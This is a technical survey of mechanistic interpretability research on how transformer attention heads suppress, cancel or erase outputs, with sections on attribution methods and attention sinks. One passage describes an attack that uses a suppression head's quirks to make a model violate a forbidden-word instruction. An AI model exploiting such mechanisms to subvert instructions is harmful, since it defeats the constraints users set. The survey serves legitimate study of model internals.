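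$$I_i = \text{average of}\;\Bigl[\operatorname{LO}\Bigl(r_i^{C} + \sum_{j \ne i} r_j^{F}\Bigr) - \operatorname{LO}\Bigl(\sum_j r_j^{F}\Bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \operatorname{LO} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The more negative $I_i$ is, the more the component suppresses the answer. Log odds are convenient because adding $c$ to one token's logit raises its log odds by exactly $c$, whatever its probability was. The measure covers only direct effects, since the exchange doesn't change the output of any later component.

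When the researchers swapped components cumulatively, starting with the strongest, swapping the first 35 (28 heads and seven MLPs) produced as much suppression as swapping all 1,057. The models with 13 and 70 billion parameters needed 36 and 34 components, respectively. The remaining components are not necessarily inactive, because some make the forbidden answer more likely and offset others that make it less likely.

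The ten highest-ranked heads gave the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention on average, against 0.86% for the rest. To see what the heads write, the researchers fed each token $i$ through a head's OV circuit and compared the effect on that token's own logit, $R(i \to i)$, with the effect on other tokens:

$$\text{suppression score} = \text{average over } i \ne j \text{ of } \bigl[R(i \to i) - R(i \to j)\bigr].$$

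The top ten heads averaged a score of −1.22, and the other heads averaged +0.12. So the typical top head attends to the forbidden word and lowers its logit. The model's replies are consistent with this. If its most likely answers are normally "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", in that order, it says "Tennis" when "Football" is forbidden.

### An untidy mechanism

Individual heads differ widely from these averages. Head 18.9, the strongest, gave the forbidden word 57.1% of its attention and had a score of −2.5. Head 31.27, which ranked twelfth, gave it only 0.04% and had a score of −0.4. Head 19.13 exceeded head 31.27 on both measures but was not among the 35 components. Therefore, neither the attention pattern nor the OV circuit is enough to identify the heads that matter.

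The researchers could not fully explain why any suppressing head attends where it does. Head 18.9 relies on information that earlier layers add to both its queries and its keys. Queries from runs where the right answer was forbidden also attended to other forbidden words, and randomising the position information changed little. The head therefore seems to respond more to whether a word is forbidden than to its meaning or position. But the top heads attended most to a forbidden word when it was the right answer, less when it was a plausible wrong answer, and least when it was irrelevant. Their attention therefore also depends on what the model is about to predict, as it does in copy suppression.

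Head 27.29 often attended to "California" even when the word was not forbidden, and the researchers used this to build an attack. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model completed the Golden Gate sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. Describing the model in the instructions as an assistant "from California" reduced this to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the top answer. Replacing the outputs of the top three suppressing heads with those from the normal run raised "California" to 59.9%, and also replacing the outputs of four MLPs raised it to 94.3%. The attack also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers found no version that worked on the largest model, but they had not studied its heads as closely.

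Wang and colleagues concluded that the model relies on messy heuristics even for a rule a programmer could write in one line. They acknowledged that stronger models might have simpler mechanisms, or that heads might be the wrong units of description.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, examined cases where suppression fails by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and forbidding the expected answer. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%. In the high-probability group, the last layer's MLP added 9.7 to the word's logit when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it did not. Attention in that layer subtracted 1.2 when the model obeyed and 0.8 when it did not, so most of the last layer's difference between the two outcomes came from the MLP.

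Average attention to the forbidden word was almost the same whether the model avoided the word (1.2%) or used it (1.1%). This average covers all heads, so it could hide a change in a few specialised ones, and Rana did not test heads individually. Results from another model, Llama-3.1-8B, hint at such specialisation. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found that banning a concept did not raise overall attention to it, but that head 14.4 gave it 6.8 percentage points more attention under a ban than when the prompt only mentioned it. They did not measure this head's output.

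### True answers against copied ones

Suppressing heads also affect whether a model repeats a false statement. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the model can either copy "Google" or recall "Apple". GPT-2 small favoured the copy in 96% of cases. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 opposed it most, the same two that oppose the right name in the name task. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, but did not raise the logit of "Apple".

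Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false answer by five increased the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The multiplication comes after the softmax, so the weights can add up to more than one, which no ordinary input could cause. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads increased the share from 30% to 50%.

Two reproduction studies at the University of Amsterdam confirmed these results and tested how far they extend. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. Heads that suppress only falsehoods should not make the true answer less likely. But when the attention was multiplied by ten, both models gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia often continued with "the" or "also". The heads therefore suppress copying whether or not the copied word is correct.

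Many of the prompts also contain the true answer in their subject's name, as in "Honda Aviator". With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 small gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. Much of what looked like better recall may therefore have been copying from the subject's name.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the two heads that most favoured true answers raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%, and switching off the head that most favoured the false answer had a similarly small effect. Either the choice between true and false answers depends on more heads in this model, or direct logit attribution does not find the heads that matter.

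The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 small's share of true answers rose from 5% to 50% without any change to its heads, though the two figures come from somewhat different sets of facts. When they also strengthened heads 10.7 and 11.10, the share was 64%, or 94% excluding about 1,400 prompts on which the model gave neither answer.

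A head's role can also depend on the subject matter. Campregher and colleagues found two heads in Pythia-6.9B, 18.10 and 24.5, that favoured the false answer for some categories of fact and the true one for others. The heads' average effects across the dataset were close to zero, so a search for the most influential heads would miss them.

### Function-vector heads

Models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, such as several words each followed by its opposite. This is called in-context learning, and it depends partly on function vectors. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of certain heads, called function-vector heads, on prompts for one task. Adding the antonym vector to a prompt without examples can make the model produce an antonym.

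Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe the standard way to find them:

1. Average the head's output over prompts whose examples demonstrate the task correctly.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

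In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing the heads with the highest function-vector scores reduced accuracy on such tasks far more than removing induction heads did. In the models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did.

### Writers and cancellers

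Han-yu Wang (2026) argues in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* that some heads sensitive to a task's examples work against the correct answer. Wang calls the heads that raise the correct answer relative to the alternative *writers*, and those that lower it *cancellers*.

The models were Pythia-410M, 1B and 1.4B. Each prompt has four example pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, each pair labelled A or B, and then a fifth pair for the model to label. In the *hierarchical* task, the hidden rule is one of four: the first number exceeds 3, the second exceeds 3, the sum exceeds 7, or the two are equal. In the *modular* task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

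Wang first used direct logit attribution, corrected for what remained after shuffling the labels, to pick 20 to 30 candidate heads for each model and task. Wang then tested these heads on pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules in the examples. Let $s$ be the change in the model's preference between the labels when the rule changes, and $e$ the part of that change that passes directly from one head to the logits. A head with a statistically significant effect counted as a writer if $e/s$ averaged at least 0.05, and as a canceller if it averaged −0.05 or less. For example, a head that directly adds 0.1 to a shift of 2 has a ratio of 0.05.

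This gave 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six combinations of model and task, counting a head twice if it qualified in both tasks. These are only candidate function-vector heads, because Wang did not use the standard score. That score is high for heads that raise the correct answer, so it would probably leave out many cancellers.

Writers gave 34% to 52% of their attention to the labels in the examples. Cancellers gave these labels 9 to 17 percentage points less, and gave 15% to 29% to the comma and space that separate items, compared with 4% to 17% for writers. Attention weights do not show how much each source contributes, so this difference does not establish that cancellers ignore the task. Wang therefore split each head's direct effect by source. For 20 of the 27 cancellers, the examples and the final question contributed more than the punctuation and the BOS token did. When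 Wang kept the attention weights of the strongest canceller in each setting but shuffled the values among the positions, 52% to 83% of its negative effect disappeared.

The table shows accuracy on 500 new prompts after zero ablation of each group.

| Accuracy (%) | No ablation | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, hierarchical | 54.6 | 49.4 | 61.4 | 57.6 |
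| 1B, hierarchical | 57.6 | 41.6 | 60.0 | 45.6 |
| 1.4B, hierarchical | 60.8 | 53.6 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| 410M, modular | 55.6 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| 1B, modular | 54.6 | 31.2 | 58.2 | 38.6 |
| 1.4B, modular | 56.2 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 50.4 |

Removing the cancellers helped in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the 410M model on the hierarchical task, removing the writers lowered the log odds of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both left the log odds unchanged, so a researcher who removed the whole set at once could conclude that these heads do nothing.

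The accuracy figures should be read with caution, because the models do little better than guessing. Some prompts also do not determine the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the labelled pairs are 3,5 (A), 1,2 (B), 4,5 (A) and 2,3 (B), and the model must label 6,3. The rule "A if the sum exceeds 7" fits all four pairs and gives A, which counts as correct, but "A if the second number exceeds 3" also fits them and gives B.

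One label may also be correct more often than the other. If the numbers and rules are drawn uniformly, one label is correct about 71% of the time on the modular task, so always choosing the other would score 29%, close to the 31.2% that the 1B model scores without its writers. On the hierarchical task, always choosing the more common label would score about 61%. Some of the gains from removing cancellers could therefore come from a shift towards one label. Measuring accuracy separately for each label would settle this. The imbalance affects the division into writers and cancellers less, because that division is based on differences between prompts with the same question.

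### Calibration or by-product

Cancellers might make the model less overconfident, as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. Correcting overconfidence can also lower Wang's main measure, the average log odds of the correct label. The model in the earlier calibration example is 90% confident but right 70% of the time, so its average log odds are $0.7 \times 2.20 - 0.3 \times 2.20 \approx 0.88$. A head that reduces its confidence to 70% lowers this average to 0.34, so the head would look like a canceller even though it improves the loss.

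A head that only moderates confidence would not change which label the model prefers, so removing it would not change accuracy. If removing the cancelling heads really does improve accuracy, they do more than moderate confidence.

The joint ablations also suggest that cancellers differ from copy suppression heads, which respond to predictions made by earlier components. In all six cases, removing the cancellers raised the log odds of the correct label by about as much after the writers were removed as before. If the cancellers responded to the writers in the way copy suppression heads do, they would have become inactive without the writers, and removing them too would have had no further effect. The cancellers could still be responding to components outside the selected set.

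Some evidence suggests that the suppression is a by-product of training on ordinary text, which may have produced heads that help with common tasks but interfere with artificial ones. The heads that act as cancellers on the 410M model's hierarchical task seem useful for antonyms, where removing them lowered the correct word's logit by 1.56. But Wang measured only the correct word's logit for antonyms, so the heads may have been raising the logits of other words too. On prompts that ask for the capitals of countries, the same heads still lowered the correct answer's logit.

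*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also interprets suppression as calibration without testing that directly. It reports that the last layer lowers the correct answer's logit in various models and tasks, even when any single head is blocked, and describes this effect as avoiding overconfidence.

A better test would be to remove the cancellers while the model reads ordinary text and measure its loss and calibration, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7. If the loss rose, the heads would be useful in general, even though they hurt performance on the rule tasks. If it stayed the same or fell, their cancelling would more likely be a by-product. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) could add detail with its method, which sorts a model's answers by correctness and confidence, then learns an adjustable gate for every head to find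 which heads each class depends on. Heads that serve calibration should matter most where the model would otherwise be confident and wrong.

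## Later heads that erase what an earlier head wrote

A later head can remove an earlier head's output from the residual stream, whether or not that output favours a particular word. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) documented this in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. Head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) writes a vector at each position, and six heads in layer 2 remove about 90% of it, but direct logit attribution still counts the whole vector.

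### Why a model might reuse space

Space in the residual stream is scarce. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream. If only the first two layers use a vector, removing it afterwards frees its direction for other information.

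Leftover vectors can also cause errors. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) analyses transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, where a value stored in one pass can interfere with the next. Its constructions therefore reset intermediate values to zero. In any transformer, the unembedding also acts on everything left in the residual stream after the last layer, so a vector that only served earlier layers could still shift the logits.

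It is unclear which of these reasons applies to GELU-4L. Janiak and colleagues are unsure what L0H2 does, though it resembles heads that pass on information about position. They also did not determine how later layers use the freed space.

### Measuring how much is left

Janiak and colleagues tracked L0H2's output with a projection ratio. If $b$ is the vector that L0H2 writes at some position and $x$ is the residual stream there, the ratio is

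$$r = \frac{x \cdot b}{b \cdot b}.$$

It is 1 if the stream contains exactly one copy of $b$ along $b$'s direction, and 0 if the stream is perpendicular to $b$.

For example, let the stream be $(-1, 2)$ and let the head write $b = (2, 1)$. Before the head writes, the ratio is $(-2 + 2)/5 = 0$. Afterwards the stream is $(1, 3)$ and the ratio is $(2 + 3)/5 = 1$. If later heads then write $-0.9b = (-1.8, -0.9)$, the stream becomes $(-0.8, 2.1)$ and the ratio falls to $(-1.6 + 2.1)/5 = 0.1$. The later heads have removed most of $b$ and left the rest of the stream, $(-1, 2)$, unchanged.

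The table shows the median ratio in GELU-4L over 300 texts from its training data. The last column comes from an intervention explained below.

| Point in the model | Normal run | Layer 2 heads cannot read L0H2's output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the heads of layer 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| After the heads of layer 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| After layer 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| After the heads of layer 2 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

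The output stays almost unchanged for two layers, and then heads L2H2 through L2H7 erase nearly all of it. Their outputs, projected onto $b$, add up to about −0.9. The amount of erasure varied, but Janiak and colleagues think it depends more on the position in the text than on the text itself.

### Do the heads respond to L0H2?

These measurements alone do not rule out that the six heads write the same opposite vector on every input, regardless of what L0H2 wrote. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the layer 2 heads use to compute their values. The heads' queries and keys still included it, so their attention weights stayed the same, and every other component received the normal stream.

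When the layer 2 heads could not read L0H2's output, the ratio after those heads was 0.91 instead of 0.12. If the ratio starts at 1, the heads normally remove 0.88 of the output, but only 0.09 when they cannot read it. About nine tenths of the erasure therefore depends on L0H2's output, and a constant vector in the opposite direction could account for at most the remainder.

An erasing head reads L0H2's output at its source positions but has to remove it at the destination. This works if the head attends to the destination itself, or if L0H2 writes similar vectors at the destination and at all the positions the head attends to. In the second case, attention weights sum to one, so the weighted average of these vectors is close to the vector at the destination.

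### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Suppose that the first number in the two-dimensional example is the logit of the right answer minus that of its closest rival. The error then arises as follows:

1. L0H2 writes $(2, 1)$. Direct logit attribution credits it with +2, which makes it look like a head that strongly supports the answer.
2. The six later heads write $(-1.8, -0.9)$ in total. Attribution gives them −1.8, or −0.3 each if they share the work equally, so they look like suppressing heads.
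3. The unembedding receives only the sum of the two vectors, $(0.2, 0.1)$. Together, the seven heads raise the logit difference by 0.2.

Each number is correct, and so is their total, but the numbers don't measure separate contributions. Removing L0H2 would leave the six heads with nothing to erase, so the logit difference would fall by 0.2 instead of 2, apart from any effects through other components. The arithmetic is the same as in self-repair, but here the later heads respond to a vector that may be unrelated to the prediction. If L0H2's output happened to favour the rival, the signs would be reversed, and the erasing heads would seem to support the right answer.

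To measure this on ordinary text, Janiak and colleagues took about 30,000 positions and compared the logits of the model's two most likely next tokens at each. The attribution of the six heads had a correlation of only about −0.16 with that of L0H2, probably because these heads also do other work. The researchers therefore isolated the part of each head's output that comes from reading L0H2,

$$\sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, W_O W_V\, b_i,$$

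where $b_i$ is L0H2's output at source position $i$, after normalisation. The correlation was then −0.70, with a slope of −0.61. For every unit of logit difference that attribution credits to L0H2, the six heads thus take back about 0.61 on average. Perfect erasure would give −1 for both figures.

The heads can remove nine tenths of a vector and still cancel only six tenths of its apparent effect on the logits, because they also write in directions perpendicular to the vector. If they write $(-1.2, -2.1)$ in the example, their projection ratio is still $(-2.4 - 2.1)/5 = -0.9$, but they lower the logit difference by only 1.2. So L0H2's attribution is badly inflated on average, though some of it may be real.

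### Four prompts that expose the error

Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts on which L0H2's attribution looks important. They chose tokens for this purpose, then wrote prompts that make the model rank those tokens first.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
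| The start of a method in a Python class | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

If a head helps with these predictions, its attribution should depend on the words of the prompt. The researchers replaced L0H2's input with unrelated texts of the same length, and its attribution hardly changed. The same replacement greatly changed the attributions of the other heads with the highest attributions on each prompt. They concluded that L0H2 does not contribute directly to these predictions.

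The replacement test alone does not prove this. A head could favour "bottom" at a certain position in every text, and that would be a real but crude contribution if it reached the output. The erasure is the evidence that most of it does not. The researchers designed the prompts to produce the error, so the prompts show that it can occur but not how often.

### Signs of erasure in other models

GELU-4L is a small model, and the study follows one writing head. The evidence from larger models is similar but less specific. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. After the first few layers, the similarity was mostly negative until about the middle of the model, which suggests erasure, and then became positive. *What Affects the Effective Depth of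 Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the same change of sign to compare models.

The measure covers the stream as a whole, so it cannot identify whose output a layer removes. Csordás and colleagues also warn that it may be unreliable when features share dimensions, and that it misses new features when a layer writes them while erasing others. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) examines weights instead and finds that some MLP neurons in the last few layers remove the directions they detect. Csordás and colleagues found that those layers mostly strengthen what is already in the stream. Both findings can be true, because a layer's total output can strengthen the stream even if some of its neurons erase.

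*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives more direct evidence that early outputs rarely survive. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Direct logit attribution should therefore be least reliable for early components.

Oskin also added up the contributions of individual neurons and attention channels to the predicted token's logit. Across 18 models, the negative contributions were a median of seven times as large as the net total. In the GPT-2-like model, removing the components with the largest contributions lowered the logit by only 42% to 50% of what attribution predicted. Oskin then looked for components that specifically suppress a rival token and found that the negative contributions to rivals were no different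 from those to any other token. The large negative total therefore does not mean that these models have many suppressing components.

### Cancellation in gradient-based attribution

Unlike direct logit attribution, attribution patching includes a component's effects through later layers, but it only approximates them. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a fast substitute for activation patching, which needs a separate run of the model for every component. Let $a$ be a component's activation on a prompt, $a'$ its activation on a matched prompt, and $M$ the measure of performance. The exact effect $\Delta$ and the estimate $\hat\Delta$ are

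$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, so testing each one exactly is infeasible.

Kramár and colleagues found that the gradient-based estimate can miss important components when their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9 through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true total. Researchers usually check only the components with the highest estimates, so they would probably never test this one.

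Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the component is in the first of five layers and its indirect effect passes only through the third. Blocking the third layer gives 10, blocking the first gives 0, and blocking any other layer gives 0.1. The result is $(10 + 0 + 3 \times 0.1)/4 \approx 2.6$. This overstates the true effect of 1, but it ranks the component high enough for a researcher to test it.

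In Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered three neurons whose effects ordinary attribution patching had badly underestimated on a prompt about countries and cities. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect for one neuron and 12.2 times for another, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation varies from prompt to prompt. They also took absolute values before averaging, so that positive and negative effects on different prompts could not offset each other.

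### Later corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network bends the effect of a change. They write the change in activation as $\delta = a' - a$ and add the next term of the approximation,

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. They also define a reliability score, which is the size of the added term divided by the size of the first estimate. Cancellation makes the first estimate small, so the score tends to flag the components that it hides. In the example above, a correction of 0.9 to an estimate of 0.1 gives a score of 9.

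On the name task in GPT-2, activation patching ranks head 4.11 seventh by effect size, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang do not say whether cancellation caused the underestimate. The correction can also overshoot when the activation changes a lot. For Pythia-410M on the same task, it raised the error on the five most important components from 22% to 47%, while splitting the change into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

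*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from another method of tracing a network's output backwards. Its estimates matched activation patching results more closely than the gradient-based ones did, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream on the name task.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) tests some components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. On a single prompt, the method shifts all untested estimates by the median error of a small sample. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same effort on testing the largest estimates. However, a shared shift is unlikely to correct the estimate for one badly underrated component. If earlier prompts for the same task are available, they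 can instead be used to identify which components tend to have large errors, and those components can be tested. This should catch a component that cancellation hides repeatedly, but not one that it hides on a single prompt.

### Checks

Several checks can reveal erasure or a hidden component:

- *Follow the output through the model.* Compute the projection ratio after every later layer. This needs only one run, and a sudden fall towards zero is a warning. Subtracting the output from the values that later heads read then shows whether they respond to it.
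- *Change the component's input.* If its attribution stays the same on unrelated text, the attribution does not reflect what the prompt says.
- *Remove the component twice.* First hold all later outputs fixed, then let them change. In the example with L0H2, the logit difference falls by 2 the first time and by 0.2 the second. A gap like this shows that later components respond, though not whether the cause is erasure or self-repair.
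- *Remove the writer and the suspected erasers together.* As with the head pairs in speech recognition, this should do less harm than removing only one side if they mainly offset each other.
- *Test components with low estimates too.* Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components that attribution patching ranks low. For each component, they compare subsets that include it with subsets that do not, which gives an upper limit on the effects they could have missed. The method assumes that effects roughly add up. When components interact, the bias grows with the share of components patched at once, so smaller subsets are safer where later heads respond to earlier ones.

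## Attending to the first token in order to write nothing

An attention head can write almost nothing to the residual stream by attending to a source whose value vector is close to zero, so no other head has to erase its output later. In trained language models, this source is usually the first token of the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token received 71% of the attention on average but supplied only 14% of the attention layers' output, measured along the direction of that output. Its attention weights explained just 8% of the variation in its contribution, compared with 45% for other tokens, so an attention map is a poor guide to how much the first token contributes.

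The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text changes its key or value, and if it is a BOS token, both are the same in every text. But unlike the blocking token in the exclusive-or example, it is always present, so something else has to determine how much attention it receives.

### A head that is active on code

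*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) calls a head active when it adds a significant amount to the residual stream and dormant when it adds almost nothing. Its clearest example is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, which attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but to other tokens on code from GitHub. Setting this head's output to zero markedly raised the model's loss on code but hardly changed it on Wikipedia. Guo and colleagues report that many other heads also depend on the type of text, though often under conditions that are harder to describe.

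To see how such a head develops, they trained a small transformer with one attention head and one MLP on sequences of characters that began with a BOS token. Usually the next character depended only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The MLP learned to predict what followed a non-trigger character, and the head did the copying. After a non-trigger character, the head attended to the BOS token, which had the shortest value vector in the sequence. Removing the head left the predictions after non-trigger characters intact but made the copying worse than random guessing.

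Fesser and colleagues saw the same arrangement in a head they trained to write nothing at positions where its input carried a certain signal. One token's value vector shrank towards zero, and the positions with the signal attended to that token.

### How attention and small values reinforce each other

The character model learned both parts of its task within about 1,000 training steps. Yet the attention score of the BOS token kept rising long afterwards, and its value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. Suppose the MLP already predicts ordinary characters perfectly, so that the head can only do harm unless it raises all logits equally. Let the BOS token have the attention score $s$ and a value that adds $\beta_k$ to the logit of character $k$. The other $n$ sources have a score of 0, and $M_k$ of them are the character $k$, which adds $\xi_k$ to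 its own logit. The head then adds

$$\frac{e^{s}\beta_k + M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{s} + n}$$

to the logit of $k$. Training can reduce the harm in two ways:

- If $\beta_k$ is the same for every character, all the harm comes from the other sources, and raising $s$ takes weight away from them. The push on $s$ weakens in proportion to $e^{-2s}$, so $s$ grows like $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$ with training time $t$. The weight left on the other sources therefore falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much training.
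- If $s$ is large, the BOS token's own value does most of the harm, because it gets nearly all the weight. Training then removes the differences between the entries of $\beta$. For a random starting vector over 64 characters, this leaves about an eighth of its length.

Each change strengthens the other. The smaller and more uniform the BOS token's value becomes, the safer it is to attend to that token, and the more attention the token gets, the more its value matters to the loss. Guo and colleagues prove each effect while holding the other quantity fixed. They do not prove that the two together must produce a strong sink, and their equations also allow a stable state with a low $s$, but their trained models ended up with a high $s$.

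The researchers looked for the same pattern in OLMo-7B, a language model with public snapshots from throughout its training. OLMo has no BOS token, so whatever word comes first becomes a sink instead. In layer 24, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly to between 90% and 100%. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the first token's lead in attention score kept growing while its value vector shrank. This evidence comes from one short prompt about summer and winter, in which a full stop also became a sink. The researchers call the match with logarithmic growth inconclusive.

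### What opens and closes the gate

If the first token's value is exactly zero, the head's output is an average over the other sources, multiplied by the share of attention that the first token leaves to them:

$$o_t = (1 - a_{t1})\, W_O \sum_{j>1} \tilde a_{tj} v_j, \qquad 1 - a_{t1} = \frac{\sum_{j>1} e^{s_{tj}}}{e^{s_{t1}} + \sum_{j>1} e^{s_{tj}}}.$$

Here $\tilde a_{tj}$ are the weights on the other sources, rescaled to sum to one. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, call the factor $1 - a_{t1}$ an implicit gate. Suppose the first token has a score of 10 and a hundred other sources have a score of 0. The gate is then 0.0045, so the head is practically off. If one of the other sources matches the query and scores 13, the gate opens to 0.95. If instead the first token's score drops from 10 to 2, the gate opens to 0.93.

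The first route seems to matter more in OLMo. When Guo and colleagues appended 128 different tokens to their prompt, these tokens' scores for the sinks varied much less than their scores for other sources. In GPT-2, individual MLP neurons use the second route.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied models with GPT-2's architecture that other researchers had retrained from different random starting points. In one of the medium-sized models, they compared the vector each head writes when it attends fully to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token with the vectors it writes for other tokens. For the median head, the BOS vector was 19.4 times shorter than the average for the others. A neuron that makes such a head attend to the BOS token therefore reduces the head's output.

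To find these neurons, the researchers used the fact that a neuron with activation $m$ adds $m\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's fixed output vector. This changes a later head's query by $m\,W_Q w_{\text{out}}$. Leaving aside normalisation, it changes the product of query and BOS key by $m\,h_n$, where

$$h_n = w_{\text{out}}^\top W_Q^\top k_{\text{BOS}}.$$

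Gurnee and colleagues scaled every $w_{\text{out}}$ to length one and compared the $h_n$ scores with those of random directions. A high positive $h_n$ suggests that the neuron deactivates the head, and a strongly negative $h_n$ suggests that it activates the head. For example, if a head divides its attention equally between the BOS token and all other tokens, raising the BOS token's attention score by 2 increases its share from 50% to 88%.

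The score $h_n$ is only a first filter, because it does not account for the other keys. A neuron that raised every key's attention score by the same amount could have a high $h_n$ and no effect on attention. The researchers therefore tested the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4, number 3594, on head 0 of layer 5. They deleted the neuron's contribution to this head's input at one position, leaving it in place for every other component. Where the neuron had been active, deleting it reduced the head's attention to the BOS token and made the head's output vector longer. They show five more neurons that activate or deactivate heads. The test measures the length of a head's output, so it shows that the neuron controls the head but not how much the model's predictions depend on that control.

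Some heads are rarely active on any text. Fu and colleagues averaged the gate values over many tokens and found that a few heads in each layer accounted for most of the gate activity. In a 2-billion-parameter model they trained themselves, these were largely the same heads on every dataset. Heads that turn on or off depending on the type of text, like the one in Llama 2-7B, may therefore be less common than heads that are nearly always inactive. Penalizing uneven head use during training made the active heads vary more between datasets and raised average benchmark accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, so at least some of the inactivity seems to be wasted capacity.

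### How GPT-2 forms its sink

The neurons adjust how much attention goes to the first token, but most heads in GPT-2 favour it from the start. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this preference in GPT-2 small:

1. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding.
2. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for position 1 into one with three enormous entries, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
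3. In later layers, the key matrices respond strongly to these three entries and produce a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, a constant vector that each head adds to all its queries.
4. Since the bias is part of every query, every destination gives position 1 a high score before the content of the text makes any difference.

The researchers tested each step on 300 texts of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. The table gives the average attention from positions in the second half of each text to the first position, in layers 4 to 11.

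| Intervention | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP's versions of the two position vectors | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large entries | 0.367 |
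| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 |

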